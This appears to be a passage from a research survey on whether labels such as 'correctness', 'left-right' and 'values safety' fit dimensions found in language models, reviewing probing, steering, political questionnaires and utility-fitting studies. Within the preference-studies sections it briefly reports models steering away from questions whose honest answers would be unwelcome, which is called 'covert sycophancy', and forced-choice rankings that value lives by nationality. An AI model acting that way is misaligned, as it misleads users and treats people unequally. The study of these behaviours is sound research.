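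Correct answers often have the most mass, so a probe for correctness could succeed by detecting mass. To separate correctness from mass, Yu and colleagues trained two probes on pairs of correct and wrong answers, always labelling the correct answer as positive. The correct answer had much more mass than the wrong one in the first probe's training pairs, and much less in the second's. Both probes then chose answers to the same new questions. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the first probe did better than choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability per token, and the second did worse.

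They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to identify the one with more mass. On science questions, such a probe for Qwen2.5 7B chose the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the log-probability method, although the probe's training data contained no correct answers. In a steering experiment with Gemma 3 4B, a fixed vector meant to favour correct answers favoured whichever answer already had more mass, even when that answer was wrong.

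These are strong reasons to distrust the label "correctness", but they don't show that ordinary probes detect only mass. Yu and colleagues chose training pairs with the largest differences in mass, which made mass an easy cue to learn. A probe trained on more varied pairs might rely on it less. Most of the experiments used fixed lists of answers, and all four models came from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. The hypothesis is about answers to questions, so it doesn't explain why an emotion direction in Claude responds to the dose of a painkiller.

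A model that gives a wrong answer more probability may also represent that answer as correct. A direction for "what the model takes to be true" would then behave much like one for "what the model is likely to say", and these experiments cannot distinguish them. A researcher could try to do so by instructing a model to answer falsely. If the direction then favoured the false answers, it would be tracking what the model is about to say. If it still favoured the answers the model gives when asked to be truthful, the name "believed true" would have better support.

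## When can a dimension be called left or right?

Political scientists have measured left and right for decades without language models, so researchers can test a left or right label against independent evidence. Such a label may mean that a model can place politicians or texts on a left-right scale, or that the model has a political position itself. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second, just as a political scientist's ability to place Bernie Sanders to the left of Mitt Romney doesn't show which of them that person would vote for.

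### Voting records and expert judgement

Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal based DW-NOMINATE, the standard measure of US legislators' ideology, on roll-call votes (recorded votes by named members). The idea, as Nourji (2026) summarises it in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, is that members who consistently vote together are probably close ideologically, and those who rarely agree are probably far apart.

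Each vote has two possible outcomes, one if the bill passes and one if it fails, and both have positions on the same scale as the legislators. With a single dimension, the method assumes that

P(yea) = Φ(β[exp(−w²y²/2) − exp(−w²n²/2)])

- y is the distance from the legislator to the outcome if the bill passes.
- n is the distance from the legislator to the outcome if it fails.
- β says how closely votes follow positions, and w says how quickly support falls with distance.
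- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

Suppose β is 5 and w is 1. A legislator at a distance of 0.2 from the first outcome and 1.0 from the second votes for the bill with probability 0.97. A legislator equally far from both outcomes votes for it with probability 0.5. The program fits the positions to the recorded votes much as Wordfish fits them to word counts, and lets each legislator's position change steadily over time so that scores from different Congresses are comparable.

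Here too, nothing in the formula refers to ideology. *Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (O'Hagan and Schein, 2024) points out that researchers label the axes after fitting the model. They usually interpret the first dimension, which runs from −1 to 1, as liberal to conservative. That interpretation works well in the United States partly because positions on different issues are correlated there, so a member's votes on taxes are a good predictor of their votes on abortion. *L(u)PIN* (2024) warns that a single left-right line may not suit every democracy, and that the scores are no use for finding a legislator's position on one issue.

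Expert surveys ask political scientists where they think each party stands. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey does this for European parties. The method works where legislators' votes are uninformative, but it gives one score per party, not per politician.

People can also place individual texts on a dimension. Lowe and Benoit (2013), in *Validating Estimates of Latent Traits from Textual Data Using Human Judgment as a Benchmark*, compared human judgements of budget speeches with the positions that a scaling model had estimated from the words, and found a speech that the model had misplaced. Such an error is hard to spot from the scores alone, because the model gives every speech a position whether or not the position makes sense.

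A high correlation with one of these measures can still mean less than it seems to. Suppose a legislature has two parties, and every member of one is to the left of every member of the other. A score that records only party membership then has a rank correlation with the members' true positions of

√(3p(1 − p))

where p is one party's share of the seats. With two equal parties, this is 0.87. To show that a method measures more than party, a researcher therefore needs a higher correlation than that, or evidence that the method can order members within each party.

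### Models as raters of politicians and texts

Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, asked language models to place short texts on a scale from 0 ("extremely left") to 100 ("extremely right"), or on a similar policy scale. For a longer text or a politician, they averaged the scores of many sentences or tweets. They tried this on four kinds of material:

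| Material | Scale | External criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 899 tweets by members of Congress | Left to right | Ratings by 597 members of the public |
| 98 US senators, with 100 tweets each | Left to right | DW-NOMINATE scores |
| 18 British party manifestos | Economic and social policy | Coding by political scientists |
| 36 European Parliament speeches in 10 languages | For or against a subsidy | Coding by members of the public |

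The best models' estimates correlated above 0.90 with the criteria. The original GPT-4 could not have seen the tweets in training, because they were posted after its training data ended. The result for senators is particularly good evidence because it compares estimates based on their writing with a criterion based on their votes. The estimates also tracked differences within each party, so the models could not have been detecting party alone.

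O'Hagan and Schein asked GPT-3.5 directly for scores for the senators of the 114th Congress. These correlated highly with DW-NOMINATE and with measures based on campaign contributions and on the senators' own words. Because a model asked about a famous senator may repeat what commentators have written, O'Hagan and Schein also had it score senators' tweets. The tweet scores revealed a difference between the parties that the overall correlation for senators did not show. They corresponded closely to the model's scores for the senators themselves among Democrats, but among Republicans they did so only after the researchers told the model to reason before giving a score.

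These results support using language models as raters, at least for material like this. Le Mens and Gallego advise checking the ratings in each new setting, since some models do better in some languages than in others. But the results don't measure the raters' own politics, because a model's correlation with the experts would be the same if it placed every text ten points too far to the right.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the second claim by asking 42 models to vote as if they were members of the House of Representatives on 1,221 measures from the 110th to the 119th Congress. A version of NOMINATE then placed the models among 1,327 real legislators. The models covered nearly the whole range between the two parties, with GPT 5.4 among the most conservative and Llama 3.2 1B among the most liberal.

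This puts models and politicians on one scale, which no questionnaire does. But the positions are those of imaginary legislators whose party the prompt doesn't specify, and a model may vote differently when it plays a legislator than when it advises a user. A small model might also vote "yea" on almost everything. Its position would then depend on which party had proposed most of the bills, so it is worth checking the share of "yea" votes before calling a 1-billion-parameter model liberal.

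### Political questionnaires for models

Most claims about models' own politics come from questionnaires, especially the Political Compass Test, a public website from 2001. Respondents rate 62 propositions on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The test then places them between −10 and 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). Several studies have found that chatbots score in the libertarian-left quadrant.

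Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested how much such positions depend on how researchers ask the questions. They gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the test in 300 versions that varied in language (14 in all), instructions, answer format and order, and other details. They also worked out the website's unpublished scoring rule by submitting 372 sets of random answers.

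The scoring rule can place respondents well away from zero even when they ignore the questions. A respondent who always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores about 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which looks fairly authoritarian. Random answers score zero on average, but individual sets vary, with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis.

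Debevc and colleagues therefore averaged over four arrangements of the answers and their keys, so that habits such as picking the first option cancel out. They also split the variance of a model's position C into two parts:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

Here, s denotes one version of the test. The first term is the model's uncertainty between answers when the version is fixed. The second is how much its average position moves from one version to another. Researchers often make a model choose its most probable answer every time, which removes the first term. In these models, doing so increased the second term, so the answers looked more stable than they were.

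Changing the language often moved the positions by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Changing the wording of the instructions or the answer format also moved them, as did asking a model to write a free answer before choosing an option, which the researchers tested only in English. These shifts were smaller than the distances between the political roles that the larger models played on request, and those roles kept roughly the same arrangement in every language. The test itself can therefore explain a modest difference between two models, but probably not a large one. Debevc and colleagues attribute the language effect to measurement drift rather than treating it as evidence that a model reasons differently in each culture.

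A score near zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean a centrist position or no measurable position. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, stayed close to the centre whatever role it was given. Debevc and colleagues found that 50% of its individual answers pointed to the libertarian left, as expected from a model that ignores the content, so it had no measurable position. In Gemma 3 27B, the share was about 70% on both axes, so its lean appears in the individual answers as well as the total.

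When told to be a centrist, Gemma 3 27B gave far fewer "strongly" answers. On the economic axis, their share fell from 61% to 21%. But 64% of its economic answers still pointed left, compared with 71% before, and the direction of its social answers hardly changed. The instruction mostly reduced the intensity of the answers. A score that combines direction with intensity would move toward the centre, and readers couldn't tell from it which of the two had changed.

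This evidence supports the claim that the larger models tend to give libertarian-left answers to this questionnaire. It does not establish whether the test's axes deserve their names. The test's propositions have barely changed since 2001, and a score of zero is not the average position of any actual public. A researcher who wants to call a model "left of centre" has to specify which population's centre they mean, and would need answers to the same questions from a sample of that population.

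### Refusals

Questionnaires also force an answer from models that would otherwise decline to take sides. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) let models respond freely to 105 statements about US economic and social policy. They tested ChatGPT 3.5, Llama 3.2 1B, and versions of each that they had trained to be liberal or conservative. Another language model sorted each response into one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

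They analysed the results in two stages. The first applied the two-parameter IRT model to whether a model declined, so its latent dimension is a tendency to avoid answering. The second used only the answered items and a version of IRT for ordered categories, the generalised partial credit model:

log[P(category k + 1) / P(category k)] = a(θ − bₖ)

The parameter a is the item's discrimination, as before. Each step between neighbouring answers has its own threshold bₖ, so the gap between "agree" and "strongly agree" can differ from the gap between "disagree" and "agree". In this stage, θ is the political lean of the answers a model does give.

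| Model | Share of responses that avoided an answer |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 92.55% |
| ChatGPT 3.5, trained to be liberal | 0.42% |
| ChatGPT 3.5, trained to be conservative | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained to be liberal | 3.54% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained to be conservative | 12.56% |

Separating the two stages is sensible because scoring refusals as neutral makes a model that declines everything look moderate, and forbidding refusals produces answers that users may seldom see. The avoidance rates are good evidence that forced answers misrepresented how ChatGPT 3.5 responded to such statements.

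Wachter and colleagues also conclude that the two ordinary models are less biased than other studies suggest, because their answers fell between those of the liberal and conservative versions. This evidence is weaker, since almost any model would fall between versions deliberately made liberal and conservative. ChatGPT 3.5 also answered only about eight of the 105 statements in a typical run, and it may have answered the least controversial ones. The analysis treats 105 repeated responses from each of six models as 630 respondents, which is the pseudoreplication that Lin warns against. Wachter and colleagues describe the study as a pilot, and the two ordinary models are now old.

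### Simulated voters in Chile, France and Brazil

Some researchers use language models to simulate the public. The political positions in these studies belong to invented respondents, so they are not evidence of a model's own views. They do show how easily a prompt can produce a left-right dimension.

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, used data from 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil who chose between pairs of policy proposals. For each choice, they told a model the person's age, sex and self-placement on a numerical left-right scale, then asked it to choose between the same two proposals, so that they could compare each simulated person with a real one.

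Political division was measured by calculating Bradley-Terry scores for every proposal, separately for people on the left and on the right. The difference between the two scores shows which side likes the proposal more. These differences were correlated between the real and the simulated population.

In Chile, the correlation for Qwen3 32B was −0.442, so proposals that appealed more to the real left tended to appeal more to the simulated right. The prompt had given self-placement as a bare number from 1 to 10. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia added that 1 meant extreme left and 10 meant extreme right, the correlation rose to 0.409. It also rose in the other two countries, and it did so whichever proposal came first:

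| Country | Original order: number only | Original order: ends named | Reversed order: number only | Reversed order: ends named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | −0.442 | 0.409 | −0.474 | 0.388 |
| France | 0.494 | 0.828 | 0.228 | 0.601 |
| Brazil | 0.410 | 0.772 | 0.039 | 0.599 |

The simplest explanation for the Chilean result is that the model misread the direction of the scale, although other details of the prompt may have contributed. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia tested the change on one model, which they chose after seeing the earlier results, so the change may affect other models differently.

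Comparing the simulated Chileans with real ones revealed the error, which an internal check would have missed. Before the ends of the scale had names, a classifier could tell from the simulated Chileans' choices, with 92.5% accuracy, whether the prompt had put them on the left or the right. The model used the number consistently, but the preferences it gave to left and right were closer to the reverse of the real pattern. This resembles the arbitrary sign of a factor, except that here the model, not the researcher, seems to have got the direction wrong.

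The dimension also depended on the self-placement in the prompt. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia removed it, the classifier's accuracy fell to between 52.2% and 55.9% across three models and both orders of the proposals. Always guessing the larger group would have been right 57.3% of the time. The models had not inferred anyone's politics from their age and sex, and the left-right axis in their choices came from the prompt.

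Naming the ends did little to make individual simulated people more accurate. It changed 28.1% of the Chilean choices, but agreement with the real person's choice rose by only 4.2 percentage points. Differences between the simulated left and right were also about 2.7 times as large as those between the real left and right. Yet the simulated people varied much less overall than the real ones. With the original order of proposals, their spread in a two-dimensional map of preferences fell from 6.2% of the human variance to 1.6%. A researcher could therefore find a clear and correctly labelled left-right dimension in these data that still represents Chilean opinion very poorly.

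### Directions trained on voting records

Questionnaires and simulations both rely on what a model writes. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, instead looked for left and right in the activations of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. They asked each model to write a statement as each of 552 US politicians (the members of the 116th Congress and the president). Then they trained linear probes to predict the politicians' DW-NOMINATE scores from the activations just before the statement began. Each probe used the activations of one attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier tokens.

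The best probe in each model had a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.86 with DW-NOMINATE on politicians left out of the training, far above the roughly 0.15 for probes trained on shuffled scores. But party membership alone would reach about 0.87, because the two parties were of similar size and hardly overlapped on the scale. The overall correlation therefore does not show that the probes detect anything finer than party. Correlations within each party would be a better test.

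A second test gives the label more support. Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts about 400 US news outlets. The predictions had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings by Ad Fontes Media, where panels of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts score articles. News outlets do not belong to parties or vote in Congress, so the probes must have picked up something broader than congressional party membership. Both results would fit if the probes had picked up a reputation as liberal or conservative in the United States.

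A probe's score can change with the viewpoint in the text, so it does not show which side the model is on. When Kim and colleagues ran a probe on a balanced essay about immigration that Mistral had written, the score was liberal during the arguments for immigration and conservative during the arguments against it. The "afraid" direction in Claude similarly tracks whether fear is relevant at that point in the text.

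The researchers also used their probes to steer the models as the models wrote about nine issues. GPT-4o rated the slant of the resulting texts. Its ratings of a sample had already agreed closely with those of ten people from across the political spectrum. The correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.61 in Llama, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. Although the probes were trained on votes across all issues, steering with them shifted the slant in the expected direction, on average, for each of the nine issues. It worked most reliably for immigration and abortion, and least reliably for free speech and trust in science.

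A left-right direction may transfer less well to other tasks. Zhang's *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* used directions trained on DW-NOMINATE to steer a model in three further political tasks. According to Nourji, the directions carried over to detecting political bias but not to simulating voting preferences.

### From Congress to the European Parliament

Nourji repeated the probing experiment with members of the European Parliament. The criterion was scores for 695 members who served between 1999 and 2004. Other researchers had calculated these scores from roll-call votes by the same method as NOMINATE. As a control, Nourji also gave each model the names of US politicians and asked it only to reverse the letters. The table shows the rank correlation for the best probe in each case.

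| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a statement by a US politician | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| Reverse the letters of a US politician's name | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| Write a statement by a member of the European Parliament | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

The control shows that much of the US result does not require a political task. A probe can predict a politician's votes from the activations produced by their name alone, presumably because the model's training data included text about that person. The probes may therefore mostly detect information the model has learned about well-known people, and only partly an abstract scale that it could apply to a stranger's opinions.

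The European correlations are much lower. The age of the data doesn't explain this, because probes for the US Congresses of the same period did almost as well as those for the more recent Congress. Nourji suggests that the models have read less about European politicians, particularly in English, or that the European left-right dimension does not match the American one. The parliament's main secondary dimension, for example, is support for European integration. "Left-right" could still be the right name if the models know too little about the politicians, but if the two dimensions differ, the name should be "US liberal-conservative".

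Nourji also found that the heads that best predicted US scores tended to best predict European scores, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 across heads. The correlations with the letter-reversal task were lower, at 0.48 to 0.62. Nourji interprets this as a partly shared structure for political ideology. But the US and European prompts have nearly identical wording, so the same heads might carry any information about the named person to the end of the prompt, whether or not it is political. Using the same prompts to predict something unrelated to politics, such as the politicians' ages, would test this.

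Nourji trained new probes for the European scores, so the study does not show whether the US direction transfers. A stricter test would apply the US probes to European politicians without retraining, as Kim and colleagues did with news outlets. Until someone runs that test, a user in Germany or Brazil has little reason to trust a score from a probe trained on Congress.

### Party language in tweets

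Voting records place politicians on a scale but contain none of their words. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) therefore trained probes on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, using the author's party as the criterion. In cross-validation, the probe at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time. The simple mean difference between the parties did so only 71.5% of the time.

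This criterion validates the label "sounds like a Republican or a Democrat in Congress", which Tam acknowledges may not match other ideas of political leaning. Members also tweet many times, so the probe could have gained some accuracy by recognising individual writers if the same person's tweets appeared in both the training and test sets.

Tam then steered the model along the direction on 150 prompts. The continuation of "Medicare for All would" changed from praise for universal coverage to a warning about a nightmare for taxpayers. But after "Repealing Obamacare would", the model opposed repeal whether steered left or right. Steering left produced an invented quotation from a Democratic senator, and steering right produced a list of medical associations. For "Packing the Supreme Court would be", steering left produced a warning attributed to Barack Obama. The direction seems to affect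 the speaker and style at least as much as which side the text supports, so "partisan voice" may be a better name than "partisan position".

Steering also changed the answers to some prompts that do not mention politics. Asked where to move in the United States, the model suggested Austin and Portland when steered left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right. Its advice about cars and home energy showed no clear partisan change. This selectivity is some evidence for a political label, since a direction that merely disrupted the model would presumably have affected all the answers.

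Removing the direction did not make the model neutral. Without it, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care", while some other answers still leaned left. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several dimensions or reappear in later layers. So a score of zero on this direction does not establish that a text or a model is neutral.

Tam concludes that models adapt their answers to a user's inferred politics. The experiments do not test this, because Tam changed the activations directly instead of varying what users revealed about themselves. They also cover only one model and one country.

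### Separate economic and social directions

A single left-right direction can combine positions that do not always go together. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of France's National Front, which is usually called far right but has supported left-leaning economic policies. The paper also found that, in the activations of Llama 3 8B, statements supporting free markets overlapped with statements supporting civil liberty, although it classes the first as right-wing and the second as left-wing.

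They therefore built four directions, using about 10,000 statements on 17 topics:

| Dimension | Left | Right | Examples of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Taxes, jobs |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | Immigration, foreign policy |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Guns, abortion, free speech |
| Society | Progress | Tradition | Religion, education |

Hu and colleagues extracted these directions from eight open models using mean differences, PCA and linear probes. They report that the directions could classify new statements, including some from outside the original dataset, and could steer what the models wrote. The directions therefore capture the distinctions in the statements.

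However, the criterion is less independent than a voting record, because the researchers defined the left and right of each dimension themselves and then wrote statements to match. Some of their definitions are disputable. In the United States, for example, appeals to liberty in debates about guns usually come from conservatives, so a statement written to express liberty on guns could count as left-wing in this dataset but right-wing to almost any American voter. Ratings of the statements by people across the political spectrum would show how often this happens.

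Each dimension also covers different topics, so the economic and civil directions could differ because arguments about taxes use different words from arguments about abortion, even if the model has a single representation of left and right. To check this, a researcher could adapt the competing-target test to score every steered response on all four dimensions. If steering along the economic direction moved answers about abortion as much as answers about taxes, the label "economic" would be too narrow.

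Parties that combine left-wing and right-wing views would provide an external check. Expert surveys can score a party's economic and social positions separately, so a researcher could choose parties, such as the National Front, that are on the left of one scale and the right of the other. An accurate economic direction should put such a party's manifesto on the left, and an accurate diplomatic direction should put it on the right. If the directions reflected only the party's reputation, both would put it on the far right.

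## What must be shown before a dimension is given a value or stance label?

Researchers can check a political label against voting records or expert surveys. Nobody keeps a comparable record of what AI models value, and a value label also asserts more than most other labels do. An invented example shows how the claims grow. Suppose a researcher gives 60 models a large set of borderline requests, runs PCA on the scores, and finds that models at one end of the second component decline many of the medical questions. Four names are possible, and each needs the evidence for the names above it as well as its own:

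| Name | What it asserts | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Component 2" | Models differ in a pattern that will turn up again | Stability across new models, items and wordings |
| "Declines more medical questions" | The scores track a behaviour that anyone can observe | Agreement with an external criterion |
| "Cautious" | The behaviour is a response to risk, in medicine and elsewhere | Separation from rival concepts |
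| "Values safety" | Models pick safer outcomes because they are safer | Causal specificity, and persistence when safety is costly |

People who have not seen the component scores could test the second name by counting refusals in the models' answers to new medical questions. If the counts correlate with the scores, the name is accurate, whatever the reason for the refusals.

The label "cautious" implies a reason for the models' behaviour, so the researcher has to rule out other reasons. For example, the models might avoid medicine as a topic. It would help to ask them for the largest safe dose of paracetamol for a toddler and, separately, how to pronounce "paracetamol". A cautious model should decline the first question far more often than the second, while a model that avoids the topic would decline both. A cautious model should also show caution outside medicine, for instance by asking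 before it deletes a user's files. Among the safety factors discussed earlier, "refusal strictness" has some evidence of this kind and "truthfulness" has very little.

The labels "values safety" and "cautious" can call for different behaviour. If a user writes that a child has just swallowed a bottle of tablets, declining to give medical advice is cautious in one sense but dangerous. A model that values safety should tell the user to call the emergency services. It should also accept some sacrifice for safety, such as failing a task because it stopped to run a safety check. A model may stop acting on a value when the sacrifice is large enough, as people do, so the useful result is how much the model will give up before its behaviour changes.

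Causal specificity means that strengthening a supposed safety value changes choices between safer and riskier options more than it changes anything else. The vectors for Kantian and utilitarian ethics failed a similar test because they had much the same effect. A model's statement that it values safety cannot replace such a test, since self-descriptions have mostly been poor predictors of behaviour.

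### The values in *Utility Engineering*

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the strongest kind of claim, arguing that large language models have coherent value systems, that these emerge as models grow, and that some of the values are disturbing.

Their main evidence comes from forced choices. A prompt describes two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. It asks which state of the world the model would prefer, and allows only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers put each pair in both orders and usually asked ten times. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ²:

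P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the same S-shaped function as in NOMINATE. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the AI model will choose the first outcome 84% of the time. The program searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the choices of 23 models over 500 outcomes. The utilities predicted unseen choices better in more capable models. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest models. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the models' activations. Asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

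Few cycles in a model's preferences are good evidence that one ranking summarises most of its choices, but they don't show what the ranking measures. A model might order outcomes by what it values, by what a typical writer in its training data would choose, or by what it has learned an assistant should say, and any of these could produce few cycles.

The paper's most striking results are exchange rates between human lives. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives,

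U(N) = a ln N + b

and calculated how many lives in one country have the same utility as one life in another. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

An exchange rate like this can make a weak preference look strong. If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₂ − b₁)/a), so a rate of 10 means that their curves are 2.3a apart. If the two variances add up to 1, a model with a slope of 1 would choose the favoured country 99% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal, while a model with a slope of 0.1 would do so 59% of the time. The exchange rate is ten lives for one in both cases, but in the second the model's choices depend little on the number of lives. Exchange rates should therefore be reported together with the choice probabilities.

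Mazeika and colleagues also had the models choose among 150 US policy proposals, and had Llama 3.3 70B do the same while playing various politicians. They ran PCA on all the resulting utilities and describe a clear left-versus-right structure along the main component, with most AI models close together. However, they caution in the plot's caption that the axes have no pre-defined meaning. The politicians' positions are Llama's impressions of them, so the plot shows which impersonations a model's choices resemble. Real voting records or survey answers on the same proposals would be a better criterion.

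### Changing the answer format

The best-known finding about how models value lives in different countries changes when the model can express no preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of 11 countries from the exchange-rate analysis. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option for every pair.

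Khan and colleagues also tested how five models' answers to 180 opinion questions changed when they reversed the order of the answer options and, separately, when they asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, each change often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. Reversing the options could therefore change which country a model appears to resemble most.

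In another experiment, models rated cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking a model to answer as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach significantly changed its ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. This is weaker evidence of instability, because people in those roles might reasonably look for different things in a letter.

The 100% result can support two different conclusions. Khan and colleagues suggest that the forced format creates a preference the model would not otherwise express. But the neutral option may instead let the model give the answer it was trained to treat as acceptable. Mazeika and colleagues anticipate this, and say that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly. Similarly, people who say they treat all job applicants alike do not always do so, and researchers detect the difference by looking at whom they hire.

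### The reply about indifference

Mazeika and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that forced choices create preferences. An indifferent model has to choose something, but it need not choose the same outcome each time. They found that indifferent models often pick "A" (or "B") whichever outcome it stands for. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, regardless of which was listed first. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000.

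If a model always picks option A, averaging over the two orders gives 50–50, which is how a utility model represents indifference. Across many models, this averaging also made the fitted utilities better at predicting unseen choices. So the lack of a neutral option does not by itself explain a consistent ranking of countries. Khan and colleagues compared each pair in both directions and still found a ranking on their four-point scale, so GPT-4o does seem to lean towards some countries when it has to choose. But this lean could be just a tie-breaker that the model uses only when a prompt rules out a tie.

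The utilities also stayed similar when the researchers changed the language, spelling, question wording and option labels, and when they put the question in the middle of a long software task. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, utilities from the different versions correlated highly. These checks are evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one particular wording, but they all kept the forced choice between two outcomes. A high overall correlation could also hide changes in the finer comparisons. If the outcomes were as varied as those in the main study, which include a kayak and a devastating asteroid impact, almost any two sensible sets of answers would correlate highly, even if they ranked the countries differently.

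### Preferences in new situations

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to slightly altered outcomes. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They kept 100 of these "ladders" after people and another model checked them. The model being tested then chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements. A model that prefers an outcome to a statement should also prefer a better version of that outcome to the same statement.

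Across 16 model configurations, the share of choices for the ladder outcome rose or stayed level at every step in only 59.5% of cases on average, although the models recognised the order of the versions almost perfectly (97.3%) when they compared them directly. Larger models were not consistently more coherent. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 Nano scored 25.3%, Mini 54.1% and the standard model 41.3%. Switching reasoning on raised the score in five of the six models tested both ways.

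The test is harsh because one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure, even though most of the curves rose overall. But it passes flat curves, so a model that rejected all seven versions every time would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curve as notably flat. Some of its apparent coherence may be insensitivity to the differences between versions.

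*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for the view that more capable models have more coherent preferences. The researchers had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they chose, so each choice had a consequence. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer preference cycles (a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle) and stronger preferences (a correlation of 0.51). With professional tasks, the evidence for fewer cycles was weak once the researchers left out models that strongly favoured the first or second option.

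The names that Wang and colleagues give to particular preferences need more support. All 20 models tended to avoid questions for which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The pooled effect was −310 Elo points, meaning a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy", a name that goes beyond the observed avoidance by implying that the models avoid these questions in order to please. To test for that motive, a researcher could require models to answer the questions and check whether they distort the truth.

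"Leisure" is another doubtful label. The researchers let models write freely, then had a language model compose questions that would elicit similar texts. Nearly all the models preferred these questions to real ones from Quora. But the researchers also found that models prefer well-written prompts, and questions composed by a language model are probably better written than the average Quora question. Rewriting the Quora questions in the same style would show whether the preference is for the content or the writing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that features correlated with their labels could explain the preferences.

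Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for outcomes that they rank highly. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of unseen choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the text won a competition. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Judges who did not know the outcomes compared the texts.

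| Comparison | Share of wins for the first text | Model–task combinations with a clear effect in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| With or without a plea for effort | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

A plea for effort improved the models' work, so they were able to do better. They also responded to some consequences. When success would fund something harmful, their texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no stated outcome. The lack of an effect from their own rankings is therefore informative.

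This result is less informative about values in general. In three of the four sets of outcomes, both options saved lives and differed only in the religion or nationality of the people or the species of the animals. A model that works equally hard to save anyone is behaving well. But the result is direct evidence against saying that a model "values" the lives of one nationality more, if that means the preference will affect its work.

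"GPT-4o ranks these countries in this order when it has to choose" is well supported by the evidence so far. "GPT-4o values Japanese lives ten times as much as American lives" also implies that the preference would persist if the model could choose a neutral option, and that it would influence other decisions. The preference did not persist in the one test that offered a neutral option, and no one has shown that it influences other decisions. Having a model divide a limited relief budget, without asking it whose lives matter more, would be a fairer test than a survey or an essay competition.

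### Does a name make a factor seem real?

The statistician Brian Everitt warned in 1984 that naming a factor encourages people to treat it as a real thing, a mistake philosophers call reification. He still accepted that latent variables can be useful. Stern (2013) repeats Everitt's warning in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses*.

Very different causes can produce the same factor. *A Contemporary Overview of Probabilistic Latent Variable Models* (2017) describes a model that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 as an alternative to Spearman's general factor. Thomson assumed that each test score depends on many small, independent causes. Suppose there are 1,000 causes and each test draws on a random 500. Any two tests will share about 250 causes, so their scores will correlate at about 250/500, or 0.5. A single factor with loadings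 of 0.71 reproduces all of these correlations, although no single cause affects every test.

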